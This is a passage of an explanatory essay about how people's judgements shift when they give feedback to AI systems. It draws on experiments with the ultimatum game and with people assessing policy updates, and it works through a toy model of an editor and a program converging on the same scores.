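The display experiment included 124 people, whose preferences moved towards the displayed numbers even though nobody told them to use those numbers. The teaching experiment had only ten people in each group. Regret did not carry over to a new game, and the researchers suspect this was because learning regret had tired people out.

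The researchers tried to change only how people expressed what they valued, not the values themselves. But those values came from the game, and participants had no reason to care about deliveries beyond the score. We therefore can't tell whether such training would change people's own goals.

The program also didn't always learn the right goal when people followed its rule. It more often recovered a reward function that led to nearly optimal play when people had learned to judge by regret. It did comparatively poorly with people who had learned to add up rewards, even though their answers fitted its assumption better.

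In the display experiment, the researchers knew the true rewards and could show correct numbers. An ordinary developer has only the program's current estimate. If raters see that estimate and move towards it, the program will receive its own estimate back as human feedback.

### People behave differently when they teach

People can also change how they act before the machine has shown them anything. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) studied this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the split. If it is rejected, both get nothing. Participants responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6, half from an AI and half from other people. Some participants knew that an AI would learn from their choices, and they saw a picture of a webcam in every round as a reminder.

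In the first experiment, with 213 people, those training the AI expected to meet it again in a later session. They rejected more offers of $3 or less than the control group did. The second experiment, with 335 people, added a group whose AI would play only with others. This group rejected low offers about as often as people who were training an AI for themselves.

| Group compared with people who weren't training an AI | Drop in acceptance of low offers, in standard deviations |
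|---|---|
| First experiment, training for themselves | 0.36 |
| Second experiment, training for themselves | 0.62 |
| Second experiment, training for others | 0.69 |

*Calculated from the reported test statistics and group sizes.*

These effects are moderate, but acting fairly cost people very little. They received 5 per cent of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so turning down 3 dollars reduced their expected bonus by less than a cent. The webcam picture may also have made people feel watched. A control group that saw the picture without any mention of AI training would have helped to separate the effect of feeling watched from the effect of knowing they were training an AI.

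*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports the same shift across five experiments and also tests whether it lasted. When people came back for another session, the researchers told them that no AI would learn from their choices. Those who had trained an AI earlier still behaved differently. The researchers conclude that the new behaviour had become a habit, but people may also have remembered their earlier choices and wanted to be consistent, or decided that low offers really were unacceptable.

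It is hard to say whether these people made worse decisions. They earned less, but they may have cared more about fairness than about a few cents. *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, from Washington University in St. Louis, reports that the researchers did not ask participants about their motives. Kool suggests that people may not have been thinking about the AI's future, and the experiment may just have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers.

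*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) reports three later experiments on how much people deliberate when they train an AI. The AI learned to respond to offers that the participants or others would make later. A selfish trainer should accept low offers, because this earns money now and teaches the AI to accept low offers in future. People rejected them anyway, and the researchers conclude that participants relied on intuition. However, someone who had deliberated and valued fairness more than the money would also have rejected the offers.

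Even a small change in how people behave when they know they are training an AI can matter to its developer. Suppose an AI is trained to keep as much money as possible when it proposes how to split 10 dollars with a person. If people accept a 3-dollar offer 80 per cent of the time, the AI keeps 5.60 dollars on average, which is more than the 5 dollars it would keep from an equal split. If people who know they are training it accept only 65 per cent of the time, it keeps 4.55 dollars on average and does better by splitting equally. The AI then learns from behaviour that may be different when people are not training it.

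In this case the teachers pushed the machine towards fairness, but people can push in other directions. In 2016 Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay within 16 hours of its launch because Twitter users had deliberately taught it to write racist and sexist messages.

### Can people tell whether their feedback helped?

Someone who trains a machine could protect herself by checking each new version and rejecting any that got worse. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested how well people do this. The 280 participants watched a program move around a grid, where it gained or lost points for collecting coloured balls and lost points for entering lava. In each of five rounds, participants corrected moves they disagreed with, and the system switched to whichever of several ready-made policies best matched the corrections.

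Updates did not always improve the policy. In a group that had to accept every update, 74 per cent of updates raised the score on the same board, but only 65 per cent raised the average score over 18 different boards.

Other participants saw the old and new policies side by side and chose between them. When the new policy was worse on average, people who watched both policies on the board they had just corrected chose the old one only 42.0 per cent of the time. People who watched them on a board where the policies' scores differed most chose the old one 72.7 per cent of the time.

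Solomon and colleagues attribute many of the mistakes to participants' tendency to assume that feedback helps, despite a warning that updates could make the program worse. Poor evidence may also explain some of them. Because the corrections came from that same board, the new policy could have been better there and worse elsewhere, in which case a participant who accepted it was right about what she had seen.

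The better display will also be harder to provide outside the laboratory. The researchers used the true scoring rule to pick the board, but a designer who knew that rule could check the update without asking anyone. A real system could instead show users the situations in which the two versions act most differently and let them judge which is better.

Asking users whether they are satisfied would not reveal the problem, because both groups were about equally satisfied with the demonstrations. The people who saw the familiar board were worse at spotting harmful updates, yet they agreed more strongly that the demonstrations helped them see how their feedback had changed the program.

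Yet satisfaction is one of the outcomes researchers measure most often. Coroiu and colleagues screened 199 records from 2020 to 2025 on robots that learn from human feedback, and reviewed 20 publications that examined effects on both the robot and the person. Most of these studies measured people's satisfaction or mental workload. Only one measured trust and one measured perceived safety, while a few considered user experience or learning effects. About half had fewer than 25 participants. This research therefore offers little evidence on whether training a robot changes a person's judgement.

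Coroiu and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which 44 people sorted crates beside a robot in virtual reality and rated whether it kept enough distance. People prompted by the system gave an average of 9.2 ratings, of which 93 per cent were positive. People who decided for themselves when to respond gave an average of 5.2, of which 78 per cent were positive. Although prompting produced more ratings, the unprompted ratings more closely matched how safe people later said they had felt. The prompts appeared just after the robot had delivered crates, which may have encouraged people to rate the delivery instead of the distance.

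### When both sides adjust

A simple model shows what can happen when the person and the machine learn from each other. It is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose an editor gives 10 out of 10 to articles that open with a personal anecdote, and a program gives them 0. In each round she scores an article and then sees the program's score. Her next evaluation h moves a fraction α of the way towards the program's evaluation m. The program trains on her score, so m moves a fraction β of the way towards h:

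- h ← h + α(m − h)
- m ← m + β(h − m)

Both updates use the scores from the start of the round. If α is 0.4 and β is 0.1, the scores change like this:

| Round | Editor | Program | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 2.25 | 1.94 | 0.31 |
| Eventually | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The difference shrinks by a factor of 1 − α − β each round, which is a half here. The sum βh + αm stays constant, because the editor's movement and the program's cancel out in it. When both reach the same score, that score must therefore be

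(βh₀ + αm₀) / (α + β) = (0.1 × 10 + 0.4 × 0) / 0.5 = 2

where h₀ and m₀ are the starting scores. The editor's original view has a weight of only 20 per cent in the result. A company that tracked only the difference would see it fall from 10 points to 0.3 in five rounds and might conclude that the program had learned her taste. In fact the program had moved by about 2 points and she had moved by nearly 8.

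Agreement also isn't evidence of accuracy. If these articles deserve a 10, the editor was right at the start and is now wrong by 8 points. If they deserve a 0, her error has fallen from 10 points to 2, but training on her scores has made the program worse. The recorded scores are the same in both cases. The final score depends on the editor's willingness to change and the program's learning rate, and neither measures who knows more.

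When many editors learn from the same program, their scores also become more alike. Suppose two editors start with scores of 10 and 6, and both move 40 per cent of the way towards the program's score each round. The gap between them falls from 4 points to 0.3 in five rounds, whatever scores the program gives. This agreement would only show that the editors had learned from the same source, though developers often treat agreement between raters as a sign of reliable data.

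Real people accept some corrections and resist others rather than moving by a fixed fraction each time, and a program can exaggerate people's biases as well as copy them. None of the experiments above measured both α and β, so we can't use this model to estimate the speed or size of the effect. In the model, though, mutual learning can produce perfect agreement without any information about who was right.

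### Keeping some ratings independent

Judging before seeing the machine's recommendation helped trainee teachers resist misleading advice, but it isn't enough here. The editor in the model rates first in every round and still loses most of her original view, because the program's earlier scores have changed how she judges the next article.

She would have to give the ratings before seeing any of the program's scores. Suppose the program keeps training on her original 10 and ignores her later ratings. Its score then rises steadily towards 10. Her rating falls to about 3 by the fourth round, because she is still learning from a poor program, then climbs to about 8.4 by the twentieth as the program improves.

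Old ratings have drawbacks too. They don't reflect anything useful the editor has learned since giving them. They also go out of date when they depend on the machine's past behaviour, as they did with the virtual dog. Praise for a detour meant "better than before" when the dog was performing badly, but the same praise would mislead a dog that already performed well.

Developers can avoid some of this by regularly collecting ratings from people who have never used the program. These people might know less than the editor, and they may have used similar programs elsewhere. But if they share her background, comparing their ratings with hers also shows how far hers have shifted. Just knowing that a machine will learn from them can change how people act, so it would help to compare these newcomers' ratings with choices people make when no machine is learning.

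Checking against outcomes is a stronger protection where outcomes exist. Suppose anecdotes deserve a 10, and in every round the program also moves 5 per cent of the way towards that true value. Both the editor and the program must end up at 10, because no other score is stable. After five rounds, their scores are within 0.4 points of each other but still more than 6 points too low, and from then on the error halves only about every 17 rounds. Anybody who stopped checking once the two agreed would stop while both scores were still far too low.

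The outcome also has to measure the right thing. The magazine could count how many readers finish each article, but an editor may want to publish some difficult pieces that few people finish.

Sometimes the machine's evaluation is better, and the person should move towards it. A beginner at chess has good reason to accept most of a strong engine's verdicts, and the engine has no reason to train on the beginner's. But a less accurate person can still improve the combined score if her mistakes differ from the machine's. If the machine's typical error is half the size of hers, and their errors are independent and unbiased, the best combination gives her score a weight of 20 per cent. The typical error of the combined score is then about 11 per cent smaller than the machine's alone.

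Averaging the editor's scores with the program's helps only if the two opinions are separate. Once she has learned to score as the program does, both will make the same mistakes on new articles, and averaging will no longer correct them. She can still learn from the program, but she will have to get a second opinion from somebody else.

The program can be better than the editor only at questions that have a right answer. It may, for example, predict more accurately how many readers will finish an article. But if the score is meant to express what kind of magazine she wants to publish, the program can't give her a more accurate answer, and a fall from 10 to 2 is a loss unless she has her own reasons for changing her mind.
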